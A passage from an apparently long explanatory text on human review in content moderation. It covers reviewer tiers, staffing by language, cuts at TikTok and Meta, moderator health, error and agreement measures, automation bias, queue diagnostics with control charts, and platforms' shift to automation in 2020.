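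Suppose a careful review takes 4 minutes and is wrong 10% of the time, a hurried one takes 2 minutes and is wrong 25% of the time, and each mistake later takes 20 minutes to fix. Including the time spent fixing mistakes, a careful review takes 6 minutes on average and a hurried one takes 7. Hurrying shortens the queue at first but adds more work later than it saves. An operator that is short of reviewers would do better to send them fewer cases than to ask them to work faster.

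## The reviewers: who they are, how they work and how often they err

Cases pass between reviewers with different skills, pay and authority, although the calculations so far have mostly treated reviewers as interchangeable and spending 4 minutes on each case. Their error rates depend heavily on how the operator organises their work.

### Three tiers

Most cases go to generalists, who apply a written rulebook and often work for an outside firm. Specialists know one subject or market, such as child abuse, terrorism or Brazilian politics. Policy and legal staff write the rules and decide the few cases that could set a precedent or end up in court. The legal scholar Kate Klonick described this arrangement at Facebook in *The New Governors* (2018). The lowest tier did most of the daily reviewing. The middle tier supervised those reviewers and took urgent cases, such as threats of violence or suicide.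 Lawyers and policy staff at headquarters formed the top tier.

A case moves up when a mistake would be serious, when the rules do not clearly cover it, when two reviewers disagree, or when the next step is beyond the reviewer's authority. A generalist can close the novelist's case after seeing the eleven earlier chapters. If the letter gave a real judge's name and home address, the generalist would pass it to a specialist in threats, who would look at the rest of the account. A lawyer might then decide whether to call the police.

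Escalated cases are few but take a lot of time. Suppose generalists in the running example spend 4 minutes on each of the 5,895 daily flags and pass 10% to specialists, who spend 15 minutes on each. Suppose also that 1% of all flags need an hour of a lawyer's time. Generalists then work 393 hours a day, specialists 147 and lawyers 59, so specialists and lawyers together work about half as many hours as generalists.

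Pay differs between the tiers too. According to Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta*, former moderators at outside firms in Kenya said they earned $1.50 an hour for viewing extremely violent and explicit images. Meta's own full-time employees handled more complex cases.

### Reviewers by language

Article 42 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to publish the number of their moderators for each official EU language. These platforms report twice a year, and the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) announced the first reports in a common format. A Danish government centre compared eight social networks in Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026). Its figures for July to December 2025 include:

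| Language | Facebook and Instagram | YouTube | TikTok | Snapchat | X | LinkedIn | Pinterest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 308 | 3,543 | 1,321 | 1,123 | 1,088 | 1,460 | 424 |
| Spanish | 2,961 | 533 | 336 | 80 | 36 | 32 | 22 |
| German | 659 | 316 | 366 | 89 | 43 | 15 | 18 |
| Polish | 126 | 291 | 50 | 49 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Danish | 25 | 24 | 11 | 56 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Estonian | 3 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
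| Maltese | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the eight networks has reviewers for all 24 official languages. Facebook and Instagram share three Estonian speakers, but on the assumptions used earlier, keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes more than six employees. At night, an Estonian post must therefore wait or go to an automated system.

The counts are hard to compare. Some platforms count a moderator three times if that person speaks Danish, Swedish and English, and few disclose how many hours their moderators work. In the centre's table, X has more English speakers than moderators (1,088 against 1,059). TikTok's count of Danish-speaking moderators fell from 27 to 11 between 2023 and 2025, but the reporting rules changed during that period. Platforms may now count only people with at least upper-intermediate skills in a language (level B2 on the European scale).

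A language can also have many moderators but few relative to the amount of content they cover. Many of Meta's Spanish-speaking moderators probably review posts from Latin America as well. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* combines the moderator counts from six platforms with estimates of how much people post in each language. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had far fewer moderators per unit of content than English.

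### Cuts at TikTok and Meta

TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024 (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*). In the first half of 2026 it had 3,738, 41% fewer, according to Social Media Today. Over those six months, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU, 94.1% of them automatically, without human review.

The entire decline happened before 2026. TikTok added 64 moderators in the first half of that year but announced more cuts in July. Estimates of job cuts in Ireland range from about 300 (Moise 2026, *Moderarea postărilor pe TikTok se schimbă radical*) to 667 (infoLibre, *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*). TikTok also plans to create hundreds of specialised jobs in Dublin, which may explain part of the difference. A union letter quoted by infoLibre lists rule writers, language experts, and specialists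 in child abuse and extremism among those at risk, so the cuts are not confined to generalists.

Meta's moderation staff for the EU fell from about 7,700 to about 5,900 between its two most recent reports, according to Social Media Today. Covalen, Meta's main moderation contractor in Ireland, announced 720 redundancies in spring 2026. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that language models replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review in 2025. Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some kinds of content by the end of 2026.

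In Meta's tests, the language models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and caught 10% more violations. In November 2026, however, employees said that some teams had shrunk to a half or a third of their former size and that the AI often misread context, especially outside English (Infobae, *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error*, 2026).

Both accounts can be true. Suppose human reviewers get 10% of cases wrong in every language, and 90% of the test cases are in English. If the AI gets 8% of the English cases wrong and 15% of the others, its average error rate is 8.7%, which is 13% lower than the reviewers' rate. Users who write in other languages would still face 50% more mistakes than with human reviewers. Meta has not said which languages its tests covered. An operator that replaces reviewers should therefore compare error rates for each language and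 each rule. If the remaining reviewers see few cases in a language, the operator will also have few new examples for correcting the model when slang or politics changes.

### What Ofcom expects of British services

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, publishes codes that describe how services can meet their duties under the Online Safety Act. The codes' moderation measures have been in force since 17 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation provisions in Ofcom illegal content Codes of Practice*. A service may use other methods that meet those duties.

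Every service should have a way to review suspected illegal content and take it down swiftly. The more detailed measures in Ofcom's *Draft Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* apply to large services and to those at risk of several kinds of illegal content. These services should:

- set targets for both the speed and the accuracy of moderation, balance one against the other, and measure their results;
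- write a policy on which content to review first, taking into account how many people may see it, how severe the harm could be and how likely it is to be illegal;
- provide enough resources to meet the targets, allowing for sudden surges and for the languages of their British users;
- train paid moderators, and correct any gaps in their understanding of a particular harm.

Ofcom requires only that volunteer moderators have access to suitable materials. It sets no minimum number of moderators and no maximum review time, so a service with easy targets could meet them with a small team. But requiring an accuracy target alongside a time target makes it harder for a service to conceal a shortage of reviewers by rushing decisions.

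Ofcom advises services that match uploads against known child abuse images to have human moderators check an appropriate proportion of the matches, starting with those most likely to be false positives, and to record how many were wrong. In June 2026, it also proposed that some higher-risk services name a response team in advance for crises such as riots, and analyse their decisions within 90 days of the start of a crisis (*Draft amendments (No. 2) to the Illegal content Codes of Practice*, 2026).

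### Mental health and turnover

Reviewers who see violence and abuse every day can become ill, though the available studies do not establish precisely how often the work is the cause. The head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi assessed 144 former Facebook moderators who were suing Meta and its contractor over their health. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that he diagnosed all of them with post-traumatic stress disorder, and that 81% of the cases were severe or worse. Because he assessed only people involved in the lawsuit and there was no comparison group, the figures cannot be used to estimate how common the disorder is among moderators in general.

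Ruth Spence and colleagues surveyed moderators for *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being* (2024). Those who saw distressing material more often reported more psychological distress and symptoms of secondary trauma. The link was weaker among moderators who had supportive colleagues or heard that their work mattered. Participants answered the survey only once, so distress may have affected how they remembered their exposure. The survey also missed people who had already left because of the work.

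Changing how reviewers see images may reduce the emotional effect of the work. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) tested this with working reviewers at Google, measuring mood, review quality and time per review before and after each change. Showing images in greyscale reduced the emotional effect, but reviewers found fully blurred images hard to work with. In an experiment with online workers, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) found that letting people uncover parts of a blurred image as needed reduced the emotional effect without making them slower or less accurate. Both studies measured short-term feelings, so neither can show whether such tools prevent illness over several years.

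Facebook agreed to similar changes in 2020, when it settled a lawsuit by American moderators for $52 million. It promised tools that mute sound by default and show videos in black and white. Operators can also offer counselling, limit the hours anyone spends on the worst material, and move people between queues.

Many reviewers do not stay long. Of the 720 people Covalen planned to dismiss, about 400 would receive no redundancy pay because they had worked there for less than two years. Some may have joined during an expansion, but a team where more than half the members are that new has little experience to draw on. According to infoLibre, dismissed workers usually have to wait six months before they can work for another contractor serving the same client, so experienced reviewers cannot easily move to a team that needs them.

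### How often reviewers are wrong

Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that Facebook's reviewers made the wrong call in more than one case in ten. In the running example, reviewers with a 10% error rate would miss 90 of the 900 flagged violations and wrongly block about 500 of the 4,995 harmless conversations. They would block about 1,310 conversations in total, 38% of them wrongly.

An operator rarely knows the right answer to each case, so it often measures how far reviewers agree. Two reviewers who each make independent errors in 10% of the cases above would agree on 82% of them. They would agree on about 65% by chance, however, because both call most cases harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

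kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. These two reviewers would score about 0.48.

Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that works for any number of people, gives similar or lower results on real content. In *Ex Machina* (2017), Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon had about ten people judge whether each comment in a large set from Wikipedia was a personal attack, and alpha was 0.45. Björn Ross and colleagues (2016) asked internet users whether German tweets about refugees were hate speech. Alpha stayed below 0.3, and showing some participants Twitter's definition did not improve it. A short definition is evidently not enough, but trained reviewers with a detailed rulebook should do better than these volunteers and crowdworkers.

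Agreement does not prove that the decisions are right. If the rulebook bans every threat against a judge and does not mention fiction, all the reviewers may wrongly block the novelist. In a Hindustan Times article, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam makes the same point about people who grade chatbot answers. Tallam recommends finding out why reviewers disagree instead of taking a majority vote, since more training may help if one of them overlooked a fact but not if the rule is unclear.

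### Time targets

Time targets press reviewers to decide quickly, and people who decide quickly tend to follow the suggestion on the screen. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Rastogi and colleagues gave people 10 to 25 seconds to make a prediction after seeing an AI's answer. People who had more time were more likely to reject the AI's wrong answers. Some moderators decide on images and comments in about ten seconds, though that is a short time for reading a conversation.

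The effect of a time target also depends on whether the operator sets it as an average or as a limit on each case. Suppose a reviewer has to close 90 cases in six hours, an average of 4 minutes each. If one difficult case takes 30 minutes, the reviewer still has a manageable 3.7 minutes for each of the others. A strict limit of 4 minutes per case would force the reviewer to guess on the difficult one or escalate it. Escalating is better, but only if the operator does not count escalations against the reviewer.

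Accuracy targets can distort decisions too. In *The Trauma Floor* (2019), the journalist Casey Newton described a Facebook contractor in Arizona whose moderators had a target of 95% accuracy. Auditors rechecked a sample of each moderator's decisions every week, and any disagreement counted as the moderator's error unless the auditor relented. This gives moderators a reason to predict what the auditor will think, even when the auditor is likely to be wrong.

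### Why people miss rare violations

People miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and become more inclined to answer "no".

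Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a breast-screening clinic over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during this routine work, but only 12% when they read the same set in one session, where half the cases had cancer.

Reading a chat is different from searching an image, so the exact figures may not apply. The effect should also be mild among the flagged conversations in the running example, since about 15% of them are violations. It is a greater concern in a random audit, where people review a random sample of automated decisions. Only about one in 10,000 unflagged conversations is a violation, so a reviewer could work for months without seeing one. If an audit finds no violations, the reason may be inattention as well as a good classifier.

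### When the machine's verdict comes first

A reviewer who sees the classifier's verdict before reading the case may accept it when they should not. This tendency to defer to machines, called automation bias, also leads people to overlook problems that the machine has not reported. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it.

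Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, compared 410 crowdworkers who labelled subjective text with or without suggestions from a language model. The suggestions did not make people faster, but they made them more confident and pulled their labels towards the model's. The model then appeared more accurate when the researchers tested it against the assisted labels than against the unassisted ones.

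The same thing could happen in a review queue. Suppose reviewers with a 10% error rate start seeing the word "violation" beside every flag, and accept it without checking in a fifth of cases. In the running example, wrong blocks would rise from about 500 to 1,400 a day and the confirmation rate from 22% to 38%, although the true share of violations would still be 15%. An operator that judged its classifier by the confirmation rate would think the classifier had improved, and might lower the threshold for blocking.

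### Does human oversight legitimise flawed systems?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green examined 41 policies from around the world. These policies assume that a person can notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes. Green argues that the evidence shows people cannot do this reliably. In Green's view, requiring human oversight therefore fails to protect the public, makes flawed algorithms appear safe enough to use, and lets agencies and vendors blame the person overseeing the algorithm when something goes wrong.

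Green proposes that a government agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all. If the agency relies on human oversight, it should show by experiment that the oversight works. The public should be able to review and approve this evidence before the agency adopts the system.

Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about medicine in a Lancet Viewpoint of June 2026. According to the summary reproduced in Pakenham-Walsh's *Who's really in the loop* (2026), they argue that human-in-the-loop oversight serves "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection" because AI can spread existing inequalities on a huge scale, a single supposedly neutral reviewer may miss harms to particular groups, and clinicians lack the time and means to question the output. They want the organisations that build and deploy these tools to bear more of the liability, and communities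 to have the power to suspend harmful systems.

The argument also applies to content moderation. A reviewer who sees one post at a time cannot tell that the classifier blocks posts in a certain dialect twice as often as others, because finding that requires comparing thousands of decisions. A company can also call a ban human-reviewed even if the reviewer only clicked "confirm", much as in the mass approval of insurance denials described in a later section.

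But the evidence does not show that a service would do better without reviewers. In the earlier cost example, even reviewers who are wrong 10% of the time roughly halve the total cost compared with either automatic choice. Green's criticism is strongest where nobody has measured whether the reviewers catch errors. An operator can measure this and change the reviewers' work if they are not catching them.

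### Making the review count

One remedy is to hide the machine's verdict until the reviewer has recorded a first judgement. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, in an experiment with 199 participants. These methods reduced overreliance more than explanations of the advice did, though people liked the most effective ones least. Even when the verdict is hidden, reviewers know that something put the case in the queue, but the operator can weaken that clue by mixing in unflagged conversations. Hiding the verdict also slows review somewhat if the machine can no longer highlight the suspicious passage in a long chat.

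Operators can measure errors directly by planting test cases whose correct answers they already know. A reviewer who closes 90 cases a day, five of them planted violations, will see 100 planted violations in a month of 20 working days. If the reviewer misses 20 of them, the true miss rate is probably between 13% and 29%. Planted cases also make violations less rare. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced misses when targets became rare again. To protect reviewers' health, operators should avoid planting graphic images where milder examples would do.

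In double review, two people judge a case separately and a third decides if they disagree. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the final error rate falls to 2.8%. In the running example, wrong blocks would drop from about 500 to 140 a day, but the number of reviews would rise from 5,895 to about 12,850. The benefit shrinks if reviewers share a misunderstanding. If half of each reviewer's errors come from cases that everyone gets wrong, the final error rate is 5.8%. Double review is therefore best kept for permanent bans and other serious actions, with each reviewer unaware of the other's decision.

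These measures only help if reviewers can safely disagree with the machine. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists four conditions for real oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who thinks a nodule is harmless although an AI tool marks it as suspicious. To overrule the tool, the doctor has to document and justify the decision, and may take the blame if the tool was right. A moderation queue creates the same pressure if "block" takes one click and "allow" requires a written reason. The operator should make both choices equally easy and check how often each reviewer overrules the classifier. In the running example, 85% of the flags are wrong, so a reviewer who confirms almost every flag is probably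 not reading the cases.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act turns some of these conditions into law for high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. For certain uses of remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Ordinary content moderation is not on the list of high-risk uses. Under changes that EU legislators agreed in 2026, Article 14 will apply to most listed uses from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

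Making reviewers aware of automation bias may not help much by itself. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 research review that training and instructions could not prevent the bias, and that it affected experts and teams as well as beginners. A provider could therefore warn its users about it, as Article 14 expects, and they might still approve the machine's mistakes. The provider could check for this with planted cases.

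## What queue depth shows

A review queue can grow because the team has too few reviewers or, even faster, because a faulty classifier is flagging harmless conversations. Adding reviewers helps with a shortage, but if the classifier is at fault, they would spend their time reading conversations that didn't need review. Queue depth alone does not show the cause, so an operator needs other measurements to find it.

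### A running balance

Depth changes like a bank balance:

depth now = earlier depth + cases that arrived − cases that left

In the running example, 18 reviewers on duty can close 6,480 cases a day. Only 5,895 arrive, so about six are waiting at any moment. If a manager finds 3,000 waiting one morning, the backlog could have built up over two days after a bad classifier update, six days with three reviewers absent, or ten days with violations at double their usual rate.

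Some cases leave a queue without a decision because a deadline passed or the system closed them. Others move to another queue. Makhijani and colleagues write that Facebook transferred a case if no reviewer had the skills for it, such as the right language. One report about a page could also open separate cases for individual posts on it, so arrivals can jump without any new posts. Distinguishing these events requires a log of every step in a case's handling. *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from TSPA, a professional association for moderation staff, bases its time measurements on such logs.

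### Three causes of a growing queue

Suppose an update makes the classifier wrongly flag 0.7% of harmless conversations instead of 0.5%. It still catches 900 violations a day, but wrong flags rise from 4,995 to 6,993. The queue now receives 7,893 cases a day and grows by 1,413 a day. The share of flags that reviewers confirm falls from 15% to 11%.

If the classifier works as before but three of the 18 reviewers are absent from every shift, the other 15 can close 5,400 cases a day. Arrivals stay at 5,895 a day and the confirmation rate stays at 15%, because the absences do not affect what users write or what the classifier flags. The backlog therefore grows by 495 cases a day.

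If violations double, perhaps because people are copying a scam, the classifier catches 1,800 of them a day and wrongly flags 4,990 harmless conversations. Daily arrivals rise to 6,790, the backlog grows by 310 a day, and the confirmation rate increases to about 27%.

The table adds two causes that are easy to confuse with these:

| Cause | Arrivals a day | Closed a day | Confirmation rate | Backlog growth a day | Remedy |
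|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal day) | 5,895 | 5,895 | 15% | 0 | None |
| Faulty classifier update | 7,893 | 6,480 | 11% | 1,413 | Reverse the update and rescore the waiting cases |
| Three reviewers absent | 5,895 | 5,400 | 15% | 495 | Call in surge staff or admit fewer cases |
| Reviews take 4.8 minutes instead of 4 | 5,895 | 5,400 | 15% | 495 | Find out what slowed reviewers, such as a new rule or a slow tool |
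| Violations double | 6,790 | 6,480 | 27% | 310 | Look for a common source, add reviewers and recalibrate |
| Traffic grows by 15% | 6,779 | 6,480 | 15% | 299 | Hire, or narrow the review band |

Absent reviewers and slow reviews produce the same backlog, and the operator can distinguish them only by handle time. More violations and more traffic also look alike until the operator checks the confirmation rate. But if violations and wrong flags both doubled, the confirmation rate would stay at 15%, as it would if traffic doubled. The operator would then have to check the share of conversations flagged, which would rise from 0.59% to 1.18% in the first case and stay at 0.59% in the second.

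A wrong diagnosis can be expensive. To keep up with the faulty classifier, the operator would need at least 22 people on duty, up from 18, which means employing about 25 more. If an engineer reverses the update instead, the old version can rescore the waiting cases and release the ones it would not have flagged.

When violations double, each score means a higher chance of a violation. A score that used to mean 60% now means about 75%, which is where automatic blocking begins in the earlier cost example. Recalibration moves some of the highest-scoring cases from the queue to automatic blocking, but it also adds some cases that used to fall just below the review band.

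### Reading the confirmation rate and the oldest case

Reviewers' mistakes make the drop in the confirmation rate smaller and harder to detect. If reviewers misjudge 10% of cases, the rate falls from 22% on a normal day to 19% after the faulty update. Without mistakes, it would fall from 15% to 11%.

The rate can also change because reviewers have started labelling differently. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a related measurement, the estimated share of Instagram views that went to nudity and sexual activity, which rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the rise to new reviewer training and workflows, which affected how people labelled the samples. An operator can check for such a change by giving reviewers the same planted test cases before and after new training.

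A long queue also delays the signal. With 10,000 cases waiting and 6,480 closed a day, reviewers who work oldest first take a day and a half to reach a new flag, so their decisions would not reflect a classifier fault that began this morning until then. If they take the highest scores first, the confirmation rate is too high even when the classifier is working properly. The operator can avoid both problems by having reviewers start with a random 1,000 of each day's new flags. This estimates the day's confirmation rate to within about two percentage points and changes only the order of the work.

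The age of the oldest case shows whether the whole queue is late or only part of it. If 3,000 cases are waiting and the oldest arrived 12 hours ago, the whole queue is late. If only 60 are waiting but the oldest arrived nine days ago, the team is keeping up overall, and reviewers have probably been skipping that case. AWS's *REL05-BP04 Fail fast and limit queues*, advice for engineers who run queues of messages between computers, lists not measuring age as a common mistake.

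### Breaking the figures down by language and policy

Suppose the five language queues in the running example hold 900 cases in total. For the whole team, that is less than four hours of work. But if all 900 are in Turkish, and the Turkish reviewers close 1,179 cases a day, a new Turkish case will wait about 18 hours.

Faults can also be local. If an update doubled the wrong flags in Turkish only, the Turkish confirmation rate would fall from 15% to 8%, but the overall rate would fall only from 15% to 13%, which a manager might ignore.

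The same applies to rules. At the end of the first half of 2026, about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). But Meta does not use an overall rate to estimate its number of wrong removals, because it acts on hundreds of millions of spam posts a quarter and fewer than ten million posts that incite violence. If 95% of 300 million spam removals were correct, but only 70% of 10 million removals for violence, the overall rate would be 94%. Using that rate for violence would give an estimate of about 600,000 wrong removals instead of 3 million. Meta therefore measures each kind of harm separately and adds up the results.

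The breakdown can only be as detailed as the labels that reviewers record. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found that reviewers could label a post as hate speech but not as Holocaust denial. It recommended more detailed records so that Meta could measure how accurately it enforces that rule. Meta argued in its March 2024 reply, *Holocaust Denial Post*, that using one label for all harmful stereotypes makes its classifiers work better, but it agreed to analyse Holocaust denial separately. A narrow category may also contain too few cases for a reliable rate, in which case Meta uses the rate for the next broader category.

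### Alarm rules

Operators can't study every figure for every language each morning, so they need a rule for when to investigate. A control chart compares each day's figure with the normal average and gives an alarm when they differ by too much, usually more than three standard deviations. If nothing has changed, such a chart gives a false alarm about once in 370 observations, according to *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide from the statistics software maker SigmaXL. For a daily figure, that is about once a year.

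Suppose flags in the running example average 5,895 a day with a standard deviation of 295, or 5%. The limits are then 5,010 and 6,780. The faulty update, with 7,893 flags, would almost certainly set off the alarm on its first day. The doubling of violations, with an average of 6,790 flags a day, would cross the upper limit on only about half of days.

A cumulative-sum chart is better at finding small changes, including the gradual drift that JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* (2021) gives as a typical use. It adds up the daily differences:

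new sum = old sum + (today's figure − average) ÷ standard deviation − *k*

If the result is negative, the sum goes back to zero. The chart gives an alarm when the sum passes a limit, *h*. Common settings are *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5. The example below shows a week in which the classifier has become slightly worse:

| Day | Flags | Standard deviations above average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,250 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
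| 2 | 5,990 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 6,420 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 6,130 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 6,510 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 6,300 | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| 7 | 6,390 | 1.7 | 5.7 (alarm) |

No single day comes near the ordinary limit of 6,780, but the cumulative sum triggers an alarm on day 7. The cumulative-sum chart takes about ten days on average to detect a lasting 5% rise in flags, while the ordinary chart takes about 44. Queue depth would give little warning, because 18 reviewers can still keep up with 5% more flags. A second cumulative sum should track falls in flags, since a sudden drop may mean the classifier has stopped working.

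These alarm rates assume that each day's figure is independent of the previous day's. Real traffic has weekly patterns, so the operator should compare each day with the same weekday in other weeks. If the operator charts depth itself, the time of day matters too, because a team of constant size may have hundreds of cases waiting every evening and none by morning.

Breaking the figures down also multiplies the false alarms. An operator that charts each of ten policies separately in 24 languages has 240 charts. With limits of three standard deviations, these would produce four or five false alarms a week, and staff would soon stop checking them. Limits of four standard deviations would cut that to about one every two months, but small changes would take longer to detect. For cumulative sums, SigmaXL mentions a recommendation by Woodall and Faltin to raise *k* to about 0.9, so that the chart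 responds mainly to changes large enough to matter.

### Short queues that mislead

If a system blocks a user outright, the case never enters the queue. In the earlier example of a staff shortage, an operator that automatically blocked more cases would have had a short queue but wrongly blocked about 1,640 more users a day.

Reducing over-blocking can make a queue longer, so an increase in queue depth doesn't always indicate a problem. Instagram's nudity classifier once removed a Brazilian post about the symptoms of breast cancer, although the picture had the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese at the top. The Oversight Board told Meta to improve its detection of text in images, and Meta did so in 2021. According to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024), the change helped send reviewers an additional 2,500 posts over 30 days in early 2023 that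 Instagram would previously have removed.

Operators also set thresholds to suit the staff they have. If reviewers can handle only 1,100 cases, the operator can raise the score or priority a case needs to reach them and leave the other blocks in place. The queue then stays the same length no matter how many wrongly blocked posts go unreviewed. An admission rule that responds to congestion limits the queue automatically. If the rule designed by Lykouris and Weng admits a type of post only while two or fewer are waiting, the queue never holds more than three posts of that type, whether ten or 10,000 arrive. A staff shortage produces a visible backlog under fixed thresholds but not under a congestion rule, so an operator that uses a congestion rule should chart the number of cases it turns away.

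Reviewers can also shorten a queue by hurrying. If they spend 3.2 minutes on a case instead of 4, 18 people can close 8,100 cases a day, enough to review every flag from the faulty classifier. But if their error rate rises from 10% to 20%, they would wrongly block about 1,400 users a day, compared with 500 before the update. The confirmation rate would also rise from 22% to 27%, which could be mistaken for an increase in violations. The shorter handle time suggests that the rise comes from hurried reviews instead.

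Some language editions of Wikipedia use a tool called Flagged Revisions, which holds certain edits until a volunteer approves them, and backlogs are a common complaint. In *Challenges in Restructuring Community-based Moderation* (2024), one user describes a group of reviewers who watch hundreds or thousands of pages and check changes only superficially, at least partly because they lack the capacity to do more. If they approve a bad edit to an obscure article, a more careful reader may not notice it for a very long time.

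### The natural experiment of 2020

In March 2020, the pandemic forced the large platforms to send most of their reviewers home within weeks. This sudden outside change to one part of the system was a natural experiment, although what people posted changed at the same time.

YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes two options the company had. It could remove only as much as its remaining reviewers could check, which would keep accuracy high but leave more violations online. Or it could let its software remove more videos without review, knowing that some would be harmless. YouTube chose the second option, but either would have kept the queue within the reviewers' capacity, with opposite results for users.

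Between April and June 2020, YouTube removed 11.4 million videos, more than double the number in the previous quarter. Removals more than tripled in violent extremism and child safety, where it deliberately accepted lower accuracy. To limit the harm to creators, it issued strikes (penalties that can lead to the loss of a channel) for videos removed without human review only when it was very confident that they broke a rule.

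According to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, and YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos, about four times as many as in the previous quarter. The overturn rate rose from 25% to 50%. It had been about 22% at the end of 2019, based on figures in Engadget's *YouTube’s appeal process is largely ineffective* (2020), so the jump does not look like ordinary variation.

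Reinstatements grew twice as fast as removals, which is good evidence that the removals had become less accurate. But reinstatements do not measure the error rate, because creators appealed fewer than 3% of removals and probably chose the ones they expected to win. In September, YouTube brought back more reviewers. Tubefilter (2020) reports that Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, acknowledged that the machines had been less precise than people.

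Facebook's results were more mixed. The company's vice-president for integrity acknowledges in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020) that, with fewer reviewers, Facebook acted on less content about suicide and self-injury, and on less child exploitation content on Instagram. Reviewers could not check such graphic material at home with family members around.

On Facebook, actions against suicide and self-injury content fell from 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020 to 911,000 in the second. The figure had already fallen from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020). Most of the decline came before the first full quarter without the usual reviewers, so the shortage of reviewers can explain only part of it.

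Over the same months, Facebook's actions against hate speech rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million. Rosen attributed this to better detection and more automation in languages such as Spanish and Burmese. The figure was still 22.1 million in the third quarter, after many reviewers had returned. This fits Rosen's explanation better than the idea that the rise was a temporary response to the reviewer shortage.

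Facebook also stopped offering many appeals. Users could still register disagreement with a decision, and staff looked at these responses in aggregate to find groups of mistakes, as Rosen explained in Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020). The digital rights group EFF compared what happened to posts removed as terrorist content. On Instagram, appeals fell from about 8,100 to zero and restored posts from 690 to 70, although removals fell only from about 440,000 to 380,000. On Facebook, the company restored 533,000 such posts without any appeals. Looking for mistakes in bulk can evidently work, but it did almost nothing for Instagram users that quarter. A manager who saw only Instagram's restorations might have concluded that the software had become more accurate.

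The shortage also left Facebook unable to estimate how common graphic violence and nudity were that quarter, because the company had given priority to removing harmful content. An operator should reserve some reviewer time for measurement during a crisis, when it most needs to know how well its automated decisions are working.

### Why depth makes a bad target

A team that has to keep the queue below 100 cases can meet the target without making better decisions. It can close the quick cases first and leave long videos for weeks. It can block more users automatically, or close cases that nobody has read.

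Meta's handling of one Instagram post shows how long a platform can keep closing reports and appeals automatically. The post, from September 2020, used a cartoon character to spread false claims about the Holocaust. Users reported it six times. Automated systems handled four of the reports, either judging the post acceptable or closing the report under rules Meta had introduced during the pandemic to reduce its reviewers' workload. Human reviewers looked at the other two and also left the post up. When a user appealed in May 2023, Meta closed the appeal automatically.

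The Oversight Board objected that Meta was still applying its pandemic rules three years later. Meta replied that the automation was no longer related to the pandemic and had only kept its old internal name. Either way, the system closed the person's appeal without anyone reading it. A queue depth chart does not distinguish such an appeal from one that a reviewer has decided.

A target for the age of the oldest urgent case is harder to game, if cases closed without review count as late. It still encourages reviewers to rush, so the operator has to pair it with an accuracy target, as Ofcom recommends. A target for the number of removals would encourage reviewers to confirm flags, including wrong ones.

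## Finding wrong blocks that never reached the queue

Queue figures cover only the cases that people review. In the earlier cost example, the service automatically blocks the 295 conversations a day with the highest scores, and about 39 of them are harmless. No reviewer reads the blocked conversations, so the operator does not know how many are harmless or which ones.

### The missing labels

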